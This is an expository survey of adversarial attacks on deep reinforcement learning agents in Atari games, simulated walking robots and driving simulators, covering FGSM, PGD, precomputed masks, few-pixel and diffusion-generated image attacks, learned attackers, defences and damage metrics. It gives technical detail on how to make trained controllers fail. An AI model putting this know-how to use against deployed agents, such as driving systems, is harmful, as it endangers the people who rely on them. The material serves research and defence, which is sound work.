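# Adversarial attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents in games, robot control and driving

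## How attacks on trained agents work and how their effect is measured

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network, called the agent, to control something in an environment, such as the paddle in a video game, the joints of a simulated robot or the steering of a car. The agent tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make well-rewarded actions more likely. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change, to what the agent observes or to the world around it, that makes a competent agent fail. The agent under attack is called the victim. Research on such attacks grew out of image recognition, where changes too small for people to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) was among the first papers to test such changes on trained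 agents. It froze a trained agent's parameters, disturbed its input while it played, and measured the lost reward, which is still the basic set-up.

### The agent's loop

At each step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, and the agent receives an observation $x_t$, which may omit part of that state. The agent's policy $\pi$ maps the observation to an action $a_t$, or to probabilities from which the agent draws an action. The environment then moves to the next state $s_{t+1}$ and returns a reward $r_t$. This repeats until the episode ends.

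The return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones usually counting for less:

$$R=\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37% of an immediate one. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. A wrong choice reduces the return only slightly when the available actions have similar Q-values, but at a critical step, where one action is far better than the rest, it can lose the agent much of its later return. Discounting matters mostly in training. To measure a trained agent's performance, researchers tend to add up the raw rewards, as Huang and colleagues did.

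Most victim agents are trained with one of six algorithms. DQN (deep Q-network) learns to estimate the Q-value of each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) runs many copies of the game in parallel to train an actor, which outputs action probabilities, and a critic, which estimates the expected return from the current state. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) also learns action probabilities, but limits how much each update can change them. PPO (proximal policy optimization) restrains updates in a similar way with less computation, by removing the incentive for large ones. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains an actor that outputs one continuous action, such as a set of motor torques, and improves the actor by following the gradient of a learned Q-value. Like DDPG, SAC (soft actor-critic) learns continuous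 actions from stored experience, but it adds a bonus for varied choices.

### Where an attacker can intervene

In an observation attack, the attacker replaces $x_t$ with an altered $x'_t$ but leaves the true state unchanged. The victim acts on $x'_t$, and the environment responds to that action under its normal rules. An observation attack therefore has no effect unless it changes the action the victim chooses, as Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*.

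An attack on the environment's dynamics does not face this obstacle. In their survey's driving examples, the attacker adds a small error to the car's chosen steering angle before the wheels turn, or shifts the neighbouring vehicles once the car starts to change lanes. The next state differs even though the victim chose the same action as it would have without the attack.

The attacker may also be another player in the same environment, who cannot alter the victim's sensors or the physics and can only make legal moves. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) trained opponents of this kind for simulated contests.

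Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the victim. A white-box attacker has the victim's network and parameters and can compute gradients through them. A black-box attacker, who has neither, can train a substitute agent on the same task and design changes that mislead it, because changes that mislead one network often mislead another. Huang and colleagues tested this approach both with and without knowledge of the victim's training algorithm. Alternatively, the attacker can query the victim repeatedly and use its responses to find a damaging change. Schott and colleagues estimate that this takes hundreds to thousands of queries for each altered observation, which is difficult during a running game because an Atari agent typically makes fifteen decisions a second.

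Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, objects that much of the field assumes a very strong attacker who knows the training details and can rewrite observations in real time. The objection is fair if the question is how likely an attack is, but white-box experiments only measure how much harm a small change could do.

All of these attacks target an agent that has already been trained. Other attacks interfere with training itself, for instance by poisoning rewards or planting hidden triggers. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys these training attacks.

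### From a linear model to FGSM and PGD

Suppose the victim's output were a plain weighted sum of its inputs, $w^\top x$. The attacker may add a change $\eta$ in which no entry is larger than $\epsilon$, the attack budget. The output then moves by

$$w^\top\eta=\sum_i w_i\eta_i .$$

Each term in this sum is largest when $\eta_i$ has the full size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as $w_i$. The change that increases the output most is therefore $\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which increases it by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. With $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$, this equals $\epsilon m n$. The effect on the output therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though each input changes by only $\epsilon$. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this argument to explain why tiny changes to large images can affect a model's output so much.

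A standard Atari observation holds 28,224 numbers. If all the weights had the same magnitude, the aligned change would move the output 168 times as far as a typical change with random signs ($\sqrt{n}$ times for $n$ numbers), because the effects of random signs mostly cancel out.

A neural network is not a weighted sum, but it has a gradient, and the gradient tells the attacker how each input affects a chosen loss $J$ close to the current observation. Putting the gradient where the weights stood gives the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

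$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x)\big)$$

One pass forward through the network and one pass back are enough to compute it.

The derivation of FGSM treats the network as linear over the whole distance $\epsilon$, which is doubtful. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an input and its FGSM version lie on different linear pieces of the network, and that the network bends more often along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM still does damage, but there is no reason to think it finds the worst change the budget allows.

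Projected gradient descent, PGD, deals with the bends by taking small steps and computing a new gradient after each:

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^k)\big)\Big)$$

$k$ is the number of attack steps within a single observation, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any entry more than $\epsilon$ from its clean value back to that limit. FGSM is the special case of one step with $\alpha=\epsilon$. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD on image classifiers from many random starting points inside the budget, up to 100,000 for a single image. The loss levelled off after a few steps and reached nearly the same final value every time. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open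 Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. PGD needs tens to hundreds of passes through the network per observation.

An attack called PGD is not always stronger than FGSM, though. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a software library and benchmark for attacks on agents, uses ten steps of $\epsilon/10$ by default. Starting from the clean observation, ten such steps change an input by the full $\epsilon$ only if its gradient never changes sign. Every other input changes less than it would under FGSM at the same $\epsilon$.

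### What a budget of a given size allows

A budget is meaningful only with a norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. For the change $(0.3,\,-0.4,\,0)$, the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute values, 0.7; the $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary length, 0.5; and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute value, 0.4.

Huang and colleagues compared the three norms by limiting each to the size of a change of $\epsilon$ in all $d$ inputs: $\epsilon$ for $\ell_\infty$, $\epsilon\sqrt d$ for $\ell_2$ and $\epsilon d$ for $\ell_1$. Suppose that $\epsilon=0.1$ and the gradient at a three-number observation is $(0.6,\,-0.3,\,0.2)$. The best changes are then as follows.

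| Norm | Limit | Best change | Rise in loss (linear estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.11 |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.173 | (0.148, −0.074, 0.049) | 0.12 |
| $\ell_1$ | 0.3 | (0.3, 0, 0) | 0.18 |

The $\ell_1$ attacker has the largest effect for nominally the same budget because it can put the whole perturbation on the most sensitive input. In an image, a pixel cannot go beyond black or white, so whatever is left over goes to the next most sensitive pixel. The attack is visible because it changes a few pixels a lot.

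Mohan and colleagues don't match the norms in this way. They bound attacks on discrete-action victims in $\ell_\infty$ and attacks on continuous-action victims in $\ell_2$, but use the same list of $\epsilon$ values for both. In an observation of 25 numbers, changing every entry by $\epsilon$ produces a change with an $\ell_2$ length of $5\epsilon$. Attacks on the continuous-action victims are therefore much more tightly limited at the same $\epsilon$, and a comparison between the two groups partly reflects this difference in limits.

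How large a perturbation is in practice also depends on the input's scale. A change of 0.004 is about one grey level of an 8-bit image when pixels run from 0 to 1, and roughly a quarter of a degree when the input is a joint angle in radians.

### Which loss to attack

An image classifier comes with correct labels, so the attacker knows which answer to spoil. An agent has no labels. For discrete actions, Huang and colleagues take the action that the victim itself rates highest, $a^*$, as the right answer, and use the cross-entropy loss

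$$J(x)=-\log \pi(a^*\mid x).$$

Raising $J$ makes the victim less likely to choose $a^*$. The attack assumes that the victim plays well, since otherwise steering it away from its preferred action might improve its performance.

Attacking DQN takes one more step because the agent always plays the action with the highest Q-value. A small enough change to the input almost never changes that choice, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. To compute the attack, Huang and colleagues therefore turn the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, $\pi(a\mid x)=e^{Q(x,a)}/\sum_b e^{Q(x,b)}$. The agent itself still plays the action with the highest Q-value.

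With continuous actions there is no favourite to dislodge, only a torque or a steering angle to push away from where it was. The natural loss is a distance between actions:

$$J(x')=\lVert \pi(x')-\pi(x)\rVert_2^2$$

If the policy outputs a distribution over actions, the attacker can use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Both quantities are zero at the clean observation. Since zero is their minimum, the gradient there is also zero, and a plain FGSM step leaves the observation unchanged. The attacker therefore has to start from a random point within the perturbation budget.

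Neither kind of loss includes the reward, so an attack built on them is myopic, meaning it disrupts the current action whether or not that action matters. For example, making a Pong agent abandon its preferred move while the ball is travelling away from its paddle may not affect the score. An adversary trained with reinforcement learning to minimise the victim's total return avoids this weakness, but it requires its own training run.

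### The benchmarks

Most experiments use environments from three families. The first is Atari 2600 games, which researchers run through a common interface, the Arcade Learning Environment. The second is simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, such as Hopper, a single leg that must hop forward, and HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner. The third is driving simulators: TORCS for car racing, CARLA for city streets and traffic, and highway-v0, a much simpler model of a multi-lane road.

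| Environment | Observation | Action | Reward | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | last four frames, each 84 × 84 grey pixels | one of a few joystick and button combinations | change in game score | end of the match or loss of all lives |
| Hopper, HalfCheetah (MuJoCo) | 11 or 17 numbers, mainly joint positions and velocities | 3 or 6 continuous torques | forward speed minus a cost for effort; Hopper also earns a bonus for staying upright | 1,000 steps; for Hopper also a fall |
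| TORCS | camera image, or speed and distance sensors | steering, throttle, brake | usually progress along the track | usually leaving the track or a time limit |
| CARLA | camera images, often with speed and route | steering, throttle, brake | differs between studies | usually a collision, the end of the route or a time limit |
| highway-v0 | 25 numbers for the positions and speeds of nearby cars | lane and speed commands, or continuous steering and acceleration | high speed, with a penalty for crashing | a crash or a time limit |

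Driving environments vary more than those for games or robot control. An observation attack in CARLA usually alters camera pixels, much as in Atari. In highway-v0 it alters a short list of numbers that includes the other cars' positions, which amounts to tampering with the output of a perception system. Rewards also can't be compared across games, robot control and driving, because a point in Pong, a second upright for Hopper and a kilometre without a crash have no common unit.

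### Measuring the damage

Mohan and colleagues write that most studies in this field use their own code and differ in attack settings, budgets and metrics, which makes their claims hard to compare. Readers can correct for some of these differences afterwards if a study reports both the clean return and the return floor. The clean return is the total reward the victim collects when nobody attacks it. The return floor is the total reward collected in the same environment by an agent that fails completely or acts at random.

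Many papers report the percentage by which the return falls from its clean value. That figure breaks down once scores can go below zero. Imagine a game with scores from −20 to 20, in which an agent that fails completely gets −20. An attack takes victim A from 10 to −5 and victim B from 2 to −4. In percentages, A has fallen by 150% and B by 300%, so B looks twice as fragile. Yet A lost 15 points and B only 6. The normalised drop puts the loss over the distance that the victim could fall:

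$$\text{normalised drop}=\frac{\text{clean return}-\text{return under attack}}{\text{clean return}-\text{return floor}}$$

The normalised drop is 15/30, or 50%, for A and 6/22, or 27%, for B. If the game's designers had added 20 points to every score, the play and the normalised drops would be the same, but the percentage falls would change to 50% and 27% too.

Korkmaz uses a measure of this form, with the lowest possible score as the floor. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an attack that leaves the victim at −20.8 has an impact of 0.995. The choice of floor makes little difference in Pong, since an agent pressing buttons at random also loses nearly every point. In a shooting game, random play hits some targets and so scores above the minimum. If that random score is the floor, an attack that steers the victim into dangerous situations can push its score below the floor, making the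 normalised drop greater than 100%.

No formula can meaningfully measure an attack's effect on an agent that never learned its task. One of the agents in *RoAd-RL*, trained with PPO to land a spacecraft in LunarLander, played hardly better than at random. Under attack it scored between 1.28 and 1.47 on a ratio in which 1 means no damage, as if the attacks had helped. Mohan and colleagues rightly decline to call this robustness. The normalised drop would not help either, because its denominator would be close to zero. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by attacking only policies that had reached at least 80% of the top score in training.

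A large drop should also be compared with the drop from a random-noise baseline, which applies random changes of the same size as the attack. Such noise should have little effect because, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, its average effect on any weighted sum is zero. If noise hurts the victim as much as the attack does, the victim cannot cope with disturbance of any kind and using the gradient has added nothing. Noise with the same maximum $\epsilon$ can still be smaller than the attack. Randomly adding $\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ to every input matches a full FGSM step in all three norms, but noise drawn uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ has only about 58% of the step's $\ell_2$ length.

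The attack's advantage over random noise also depends on the number of inputs. The linear estimate that gave the aligned change a 168-fold advantage over random signs for an Atari observation gives it only a 3.3-fold advantage for Hopper's 11 inputs. Noise should therefore be much closer in effect to the attack on a simulated robot than on an Atari game, even if the two agents are equally robust. When the attacker is another player, noise on the observation is the wrong comparison, and *Adversarial Policies* instead used opponents that move at random or do nothing.

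## Changing the pixels in Atari games

Huang and colleagues attacked agents in four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each game they trained agents with A3C, TRPO and DQN, using five random initialisations per algorithm, and kept at most the best three policies from each set of five. Some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest, produced only one policy good enough to keep. All the policies had the same network design and took pixel values from 0 to 1 as input. Each reported score is an average over ten games.

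### Small changes to every pixel

With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.001, white-box FGSM cut the return by half or more in many of these pairs. This changes each pixel by at most a quarter of a grey level, so converting the image back to 8 bits removes the change. An attacker would probably have to alter the numbers inside the agent's software to use it.

DQN agents were the most vulnerable, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Huang and colleagues do not explain why. They trained the TRPO and A3C policies for 200 million steps each, but for DQN they report only the training time, two days. Some of the gap could therefore come from the amount of training rather than the algorithm.

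The attack also worked when Huang and colleagues computed the changes on a substitute policy. It did less damage when the substitute came from the same algorithm with a different initialisation, and less still when it came from a different algorithm. Even then, the return fell considerably in most games, particularly when the limit on the changes was higher.

They ran no random-noise baseline, so their results alone do not show how much the direction of the change matters. *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) made that comparison for an A3C agent playing Pong from 42 × 42 images. Noise of up to 0.02 hardly affected the agent, while noise of 0.05 or more did severe damage. FGSM succeeded at 0.001, so noise had to be at least 20 times as large to do serious harm. The linear estimate for 1,764 inputs gives FGSM a 42-fold advantage over random signs, which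 is the same order of magnitude. The match is only loose because Kos and Song drew their noise between 0 and its maximum, so it also brightened the whole picture, and some of the damage at 0.05 may come from that.

Kos and Song then varied how often the attacker acts, keeping $\epsilon$ at 0.001. Altering only every tenth frame did little harm, although sparse attacks worked better when the attacker chose frames in which the critic predicted a high return. Computing a new change every tenth frame and reusing it on the frames in between did as much harm as computing one for every frame, so a change that misleads the agent on one frame evidently misleads it on the next few as well.

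### One mask for a whole game

If the same change works across frames, an attacker may be able to prepare it in advance. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021) did this for DQN, PPO and A2C agents playing Pong, Breakout and Freeway. (A2C is a version of A3C that updates its parallel copies together. In Freeway the player crosses a busy road as often as possible.) Their attacker has white-box access, records one game and keeps the observations in which the victim's Q-values differ most between actions. The attacker then builds a mask, a fixed pattern of changes to add to every later observation.

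The mask starts at zero, and the attacker goes through the recorded observations one by one. Whenever the current mask fails to change the victim's action, an algorithm called DeepFool looks for the smallest addition that would. Let $a$ be the victim's present choice and $b$ the action that is easiest to switch to. Each step of DeepFool adds

$$\Delta r=\frac{|Q(x,b)-Q(x,a)|}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\,w,\qquad w=\nabla_xQ(x,b)-\nabla_xQ(x,a).$$

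Moving along $w$ raises $b$'s Q-value relative to $a$'s as fast as possible, and the fraction sets the step length that would make the two Q-values equal if the network were linear. The attacker adds this step to the mask and caps every entry at $\epsilon$. The goal is a mask that changes the action in 95% of the recorded observations.

Preparing a mask for Pong took an average of 11 to 138 seconds, depending on the victim and the type of mask. Adding it during play took 0.027 milliseconds, well under the roughly 16 milliseconds between video frames. FGSM is also fast enough, at 1.3 to 2.1 milliseconds, but it computes changes to all four frames of an observation after the last one arrives. The first three are already in the agent's memory by then, so the attacker has to rewrite that memory. A mask that is identical for every frame avoids this because the attacker can add it to each frame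 as it arrives.

FGSM did the most damage for a given perturbation size. Precomputed masks with a separate pattern for each of the four frames came second in almost every test, and they at least halved the return in all nine pairs of game and algorithm from $\epsilon=0.004$, about one grey level. Precomputing the attack therefore weakens it only slightly. At $\epsilon=0.01$ every attack destroyed the victim's performance, except against the PPO agent in Freeway. Random noise of the same size caused no significant drop.

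### A few pixels changed a lot

Huang and colleagues' $\ell_1$ attacks concentrate the change on a few pixels. A budget corresponding to $\epsilon=0.001$ can turn about 28 of an observation's 28,224 pixel values from black to white. In one Pong example, the best such change added what looked like a second ball below the real one. The DQN agent, which had chosen a good move on the clean image, missed the real ball and lost the point.

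At the same nominal $\epsilon$, the $\ell_1$ attacks caused the largest drops. They also transferred best. For most games and algorithms, changes computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm did nearly as much damage as changes computed on the victim itself. This may be because any competent Pong agent has to react to something that looks like a ball, as the fake ball does, whereas noise at a quarter of a grey level exploits the details of one network.

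Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, looked for the smallest number of pixels that would do. They attacked DQN, PPO, A2C and ACKTR (another actor-critic method) in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Qbert and BeamRider. Their attacker never sees the network, but can submit an image and read off the action probabilities. If $a$ is the victim's choice on the clean image, the attacker tries to maximise

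$$D=\max_{b\neq a}\pi(b\mid x')-\pi(a\mid x').$$

When $D$ is positive, another action has become the most probable and the victim switches to it. A genetic algorithm searches for suitable pixels. It starts with ten random guesses about positions and brightness values, keeps the best two, and recombines and mutates them. It stops when the victim switches or after 400 queries. In the pixel-count tests, Qu and colleagues attacked only the frames in which the victim was more certain of its action than average.

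Changing four or fewer pixels was enough to defeat the policies almost completely in most of the games. In Breakout, changing a single pixel cut the return of all four agents by more than half. In Qbert, changing two pixels reduced the DQN agent's score from 10,000 points to 0.

A search of up to 400 queries per frame is slow, but here too the attacker can reuse earlier results. The search finished much faster when Qu and colleagues started it from the pixels that had worked on the previous attacked frame, and sometimes those pixels worked again without any search.

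### Which games fell first

These experiments don't give a single ranking of the games, because some let the attacker change every pixel by up to 0.001 and others allow a change to only one pixel. Breakout was the easiest to attack when measured by the number of pixels changed. Qu and colleagues give part of the reason: when the paddle misses the ball, the agent loses one of its five lives and so has less time to score. In a test on the DQN agent, changing one pixel in an average of six frames, in games averaging 535 frames, reduced the score from 224 to 13.7. The size of the ball may also matter. It covers only a pixel or two at this resolution, so the agent could mistake one bright pixel for a ball, though Qu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

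The clearest contrast under an $\ell_\infty$ budget is between Pong and Freeway, but only when the agents have some protection. Tekgul and colleagues attacked unprotected DQN agents with FGSM at 0.01 and reduced them to the worst possible score in both games. They also attacked agents trained with SA-DQN, a version of DQN that penalises the network during training if small changes to the image could alter its decisions. The training budget was 1/255, or about 0.004.

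| Budget | Pong, FGSM | Pong, one mask for every frame | Freeway, FGSM | Freeway, one mask for every frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 21.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 0.01 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 0.02 | −14.6 | −20.6 | 29.8 | 29.4 |
| 0.05 | −21.0 | −20.6 | 21.1 | 21.1 |

At 0.02, the mask causes a normalised drop in score of 99% in Pong and 2% in Freeway, taking zero as the lowest score in Freeway. The protected agent scores lower in Freeway than the ordinary DQN agent, which scored 34 without an attack.

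Tekgul and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the rules of the games may. A missed ball in Pong gives the opponent a point, whereas a collision in Freeway only pushes the player back, so an agent that ignores the cars and keeps walking forward still gets across fairly often. At 0.05, the Freeway agent scored between 20.9 and 21.1 under all five attacks, as would be expected if it had stopped reacting to the traffic. If so, Freeway's lenient rules explain the score as much as the agent's robustness does.

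Like the ranking of games, the ranking of algorithms by robustness varies between studies. DQN was the least robust in Huang and colleagues' tests, but Qu and colleagues found that in Space Invaders A2C started with a higher score than DQN and lost it faster. In Pong and Seaquest, their DQN agents seemed to withstand the attacks better than PPO as the attacker targeted increasingly uncertain frames. They attribute this to how they selected frames, since DQN's outputs rarely met the certainty threshold and the attacker therefore altered fewer frames.

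### Images that show a different scene

SA-DQN's perfect score in Pong at 0.01 shows that training can protect an agent against noise of a limited size. Kos and Song had found something similar on a smaller scale in 2017, when an agent retrained on FGSM images also withstood FGSM at budgets it had not trained on. Such training relies on the attacker not changing what the picture shows. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SHIFT, an attack that replaces the victim's image with a realistic one of a different situation, for example with an extra car on the road. SHIFT resembles the fake ball of 2017, but has no limit on how much any pixel may change.

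SHIFT uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a plausible image by removing the noise in steps. Sun and colleagues trained one for each environment to generate the next frame from the last four frames and actions. During the attack, two signals adjust the image at each step. One lowers $Q(s_t,\pi(x'_t))$, the value in the true state of the action the victim would take after seeing the false image, so the attacker looks for a harmful action rather than just a different one. The other comes from a network trained on clean frames and keeps the image realistic. The attacker needs the true state and white-box access to the victim, including its defences.

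The attack has two versions. SHIFT-O generates each false frame from the true history, so only a detail of the scene is wrong. SHIFT-I generates each one from the false frames the victim has already seen, so the game the victim sees drifts away from the real one.

Sun and colleagues attacked an undefended DQN agent and five defended ones. SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN train the agent to keep its decisions steady under small noise. DMBP puts a diffusion model in front of the agent to restore the true image, and DP-DQN combines such a model with a pessimistic policy. The environments were Pong, Freeway, BankHeist, RoadRunner, the shooting game Doom and the driving simulator AirSim. Each cell below gives the average return under SHIFT-O, then SHIFT-I, with the attacker acting at every step.

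| Environment | Plain DQN, no attack | Plain DQN | SA-DQN | WocaR-DQN | CAR-DQN | DP-DQN | DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 / −21.0 | −21.0 / −20.8 | −21.0 / −21.0 | −20.8 / −21.0 | −20.6 / −21.0 | −14.0 / −20.6 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 1.2 / 12.2 | 19.4 / 19.4 | 20.2 / 20.2 | 10.2 / 15.0 | 21.8 / 10.6 | 22.0 / 19.2 |
| BankHeist | 680 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 12 / 0 | 15 / 0 | 20 / 0 |
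| RoadRunner | 13,500 | 0 / 0 | 480 / 0 | 120 / 0 | 1,100 / 260 | 220 / 0 | 240 / 0 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −354 / −318 | −375 / −337 | −300 / −310 | −335 / −336 | −116 / −303 | −185 / −302 |
| AirSim | 40.3 | 9.8 / 6.2 | 5.4 / 3.7 | 5.2 / 5.1 | 0.9 / 0.6 | 18.8 / 4.8 | 20.8 / 6.2 |

Training against small noise gave almost no protection outside Freeway, and in AirSim the three agents trained that way scored lower than the plain one. The two filters helped more against SHIFT-O. The table gives an unattacked score only for the plain agent, so it is unclear exactly how much each defended agent lost. Sun and colleagues report a loss of more than half the reward, which overstates the damage to several of the defended agents in Freeway. SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN again scored about 20 there, close to SA-DQN's score under the strongest attacks by Tekgul and colleagues.

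On Freeway, attacks on DP-DQN varied widely in how much they lowered the score. PGD left the agent with 30.0 points at a budget of 1/255 and 29.0 at 15/255, and an attacker that learned its perturbations by reinforcement learning also left it with 29.0 at the larger budget. SHIFT-O brought the score down to 21.8 and SHIFT-I to 10.6. Rotating the image by one degree changed the victim's action at 27% of steps but left it with 27.2 points, whereas SHIFT-O did more harm while changing only 23% of actions. The harm evidently depended more on which actions the attack caused than on how many it changed.

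Simple image changes, made without a diffusion model, can also defeat noise-trained agents. Sun and colleagues tested changes that Korkmaz had proposed in 2023, none of which uses the victim's network. In Pong, a one-degree rotation reduced SA-DQN's score to −18 and a one-pixel shift reduced it to −21. With the DMBP filter, the agent scored 14.6 and 17.8. SHIFT therefore stands out because it also gets past the filters, which can undo a shift or a blur but have no basis for removing a car that looks real.

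Agents fail against SHIFT, however, for a different reason than they fail against noise. An image with a quarter of a grey level of noise still contains everything the agent needs to play well. Under SHIFT-I the agent sees a game that is not taking place. No amount of training would let it choose well from those images alone, so it would have to notice the deception. Two detectors that compare successive frames missed both versions of SHIFT in Freeway, though they caught PGD at 15/255. Sun and colleagues point out that a single true frame would expose SHIFT-I.

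They also describe the attack as fast enough to run in real time, taking about 0.2 seconds per image. An Atari agent that acts fifteen times a second makes three decisions in that time, so the game would have to run slower than normal for the attack to keep up.

The environments differ most when the attacker acts less often. With SHIFT-O limited to the quarter of steps where the victim's choice mattered most, the plain agent still lost almost everything in Pong (−20.8), RoadRunner (160) and BankHeist (50). It kept about half its score in AirSim (20.8) and more than half in Freeway (19.6), and in Doom it fell only from 75.4 to 55.0. SHIFT-I is not comparable at this setting because it keeps feeding the victim imaginary frames between attacks. In Freeway, SHIFT-I lowered the plain agent's score further when it attacked a quarter of steps (to 6.2) than when it attacked every step (to 12.2),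 although Sun and colleagues report that damage generally grows with frequency. They do not explain this exception or the differences between environments.

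## Learned worst-case attacks on simulated walking robots

An attack can change many of a victim's actions and still barely reduce its reward, as happened with the rotated images in Freeway. To do the most damage, an attacker has to work out which wrong actions matter and how their effects build up over time. Researchers have studied this mostly on simulated walking robots, whose observations contain few enough numbers for an attacker to learn by trial and error.

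Besides Hopper and HalfCheetah, these attacks are usually tested on Walker2d, a two-legged robot whose observations contain 17 numbers, and Ant, a four-legged one with 111 observation numbers and eight torques. A fall ends the episode for Walker2d, as it does for Hopper. Most of these experiments apply an $\ell_\infty$ budget to normalised observations. Normalisation usually divides each number by its standard deviation, so a budget of 0.075 lets the attacker shift every number by up to 7.5% of its standard deviation.

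### The state-adversarial decision process

An agent's interaction with its environment is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) extends this to a state-adversarial version, which adds a set $B(s)$ of observations that the attacker may show the agent in state $s$, and an attacker $\nu$ that picks one of them. For the robots, $B(s)$ contains every observation the $\ell_\infty$ budget allows.

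At each step, the victim receives a false observation $\hat s=\nu(s)$ in place of the true state $s$ and draws its action $a$ from $\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)$. The environment then moves from $s$ to $s'$ and returns the reward $R(s,a,s')$.

If the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment, like the physics. The attacker then faces an ordinary decision process of its own, where its action is the choice of $\hat s$ and its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. Finding the strongest attack is therefore a reinforcement learning problem. Its solution satisfies a Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

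$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\big]$$

$\tilde V(s)$ is the return the victim can expect from state $s$ under the strongest attack. The term $\gamma\tilde V(s')$ makes the attacker plan ahead, because accepting a small loss now may be worthwhile if the next state gives it a better opportunity to attack. Zhang and colleagues proved that repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to the true $\tilde V$, so a computer can find the strongest attack exactly in a small environment. A robot has infinitely many states, so the attacker has to approximate.

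A victim can be vulnerable even if it doesn't use a neural network. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) computed the best policy for a small grid world, assuming the agent observes its true position, and stored it as a table. An attacker that could shift the observed position by one cell made the agent walk into a trap repeatedly.

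A policy can also be safe from attack but useless. In a three-state example from the 2020 paper, a policy that acts at random loses no reward under attack because it ignores its observations, while the best policy's reward falls to zero.

### Two attacks that use gradients

The 2020 paper introduced two attacks for continuous actions. Maximal action difference, or MAD, pushes the victim's torques as far as possible from their normal values. PPO draws its torques from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and a fixed covariance $\Sigma$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the victim's action distributions at the true and false observations then depends only on the means, and MAD maximises

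$$\big(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\big)^{\!\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\big(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\big).$$

The maximal action difference (MAD) attack adds random noise to its gradient steps because the gradient is zero at the true observation. It maximizes only the immediate change in action, so the change in torque it finds may not hurt the robot's performance.

Robust Sarsa looks for a harmful change. It needs Q-values, which PPO does not learn, so the attacker watches the frozen victim and trains its own network to estimate them. Sarsa is a standard method for this, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. It moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $r+\gamma Q(s',a')$. Zhang and colleagues found that the estimate is a poor guide if it jumps whenever the action changes slightly, so they added a penalty for such jumps:

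$$L=\sum_i\big[r_i+\gamma Q(s'_i,a'_i)-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2+\lambda\sum_i\max_{\hat a\,\text{near}\,a_i}\big[Q(s_i,\hat a)-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2$$

Once the network is trained, the attacker adjusts $\hat s$ in small gradient steps that lower $Q(s,\mu(\hat s))$. The first argument of $Q$ is the true state $s$ because the torque acts on the robot in its actual state. An older attack of this type used the false observation there, and Zhang and colleagues report that correcting this made the attack more successful.

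Robust Sarsa looks ahead, but it computes Q-values as if the victim will see true observations from the next step on. It can therefore miss an attack whose early steps do little harm by themselves but set up the later ones.

### Training the attacker

The 2021 paper solves the attacker's decision problem directly by training a neural network as the attacker. The network reads the true state and outputs a change for every observation number, and the program clips each change to the budget before passing the altered observation to the victim. The attacker's reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed, and PPO updates the attacker's network after each batch of steps. Later papers call this attack SA-RL. It requires running the victim many times with altered inputs, but it doesn't need the victim's gradients.

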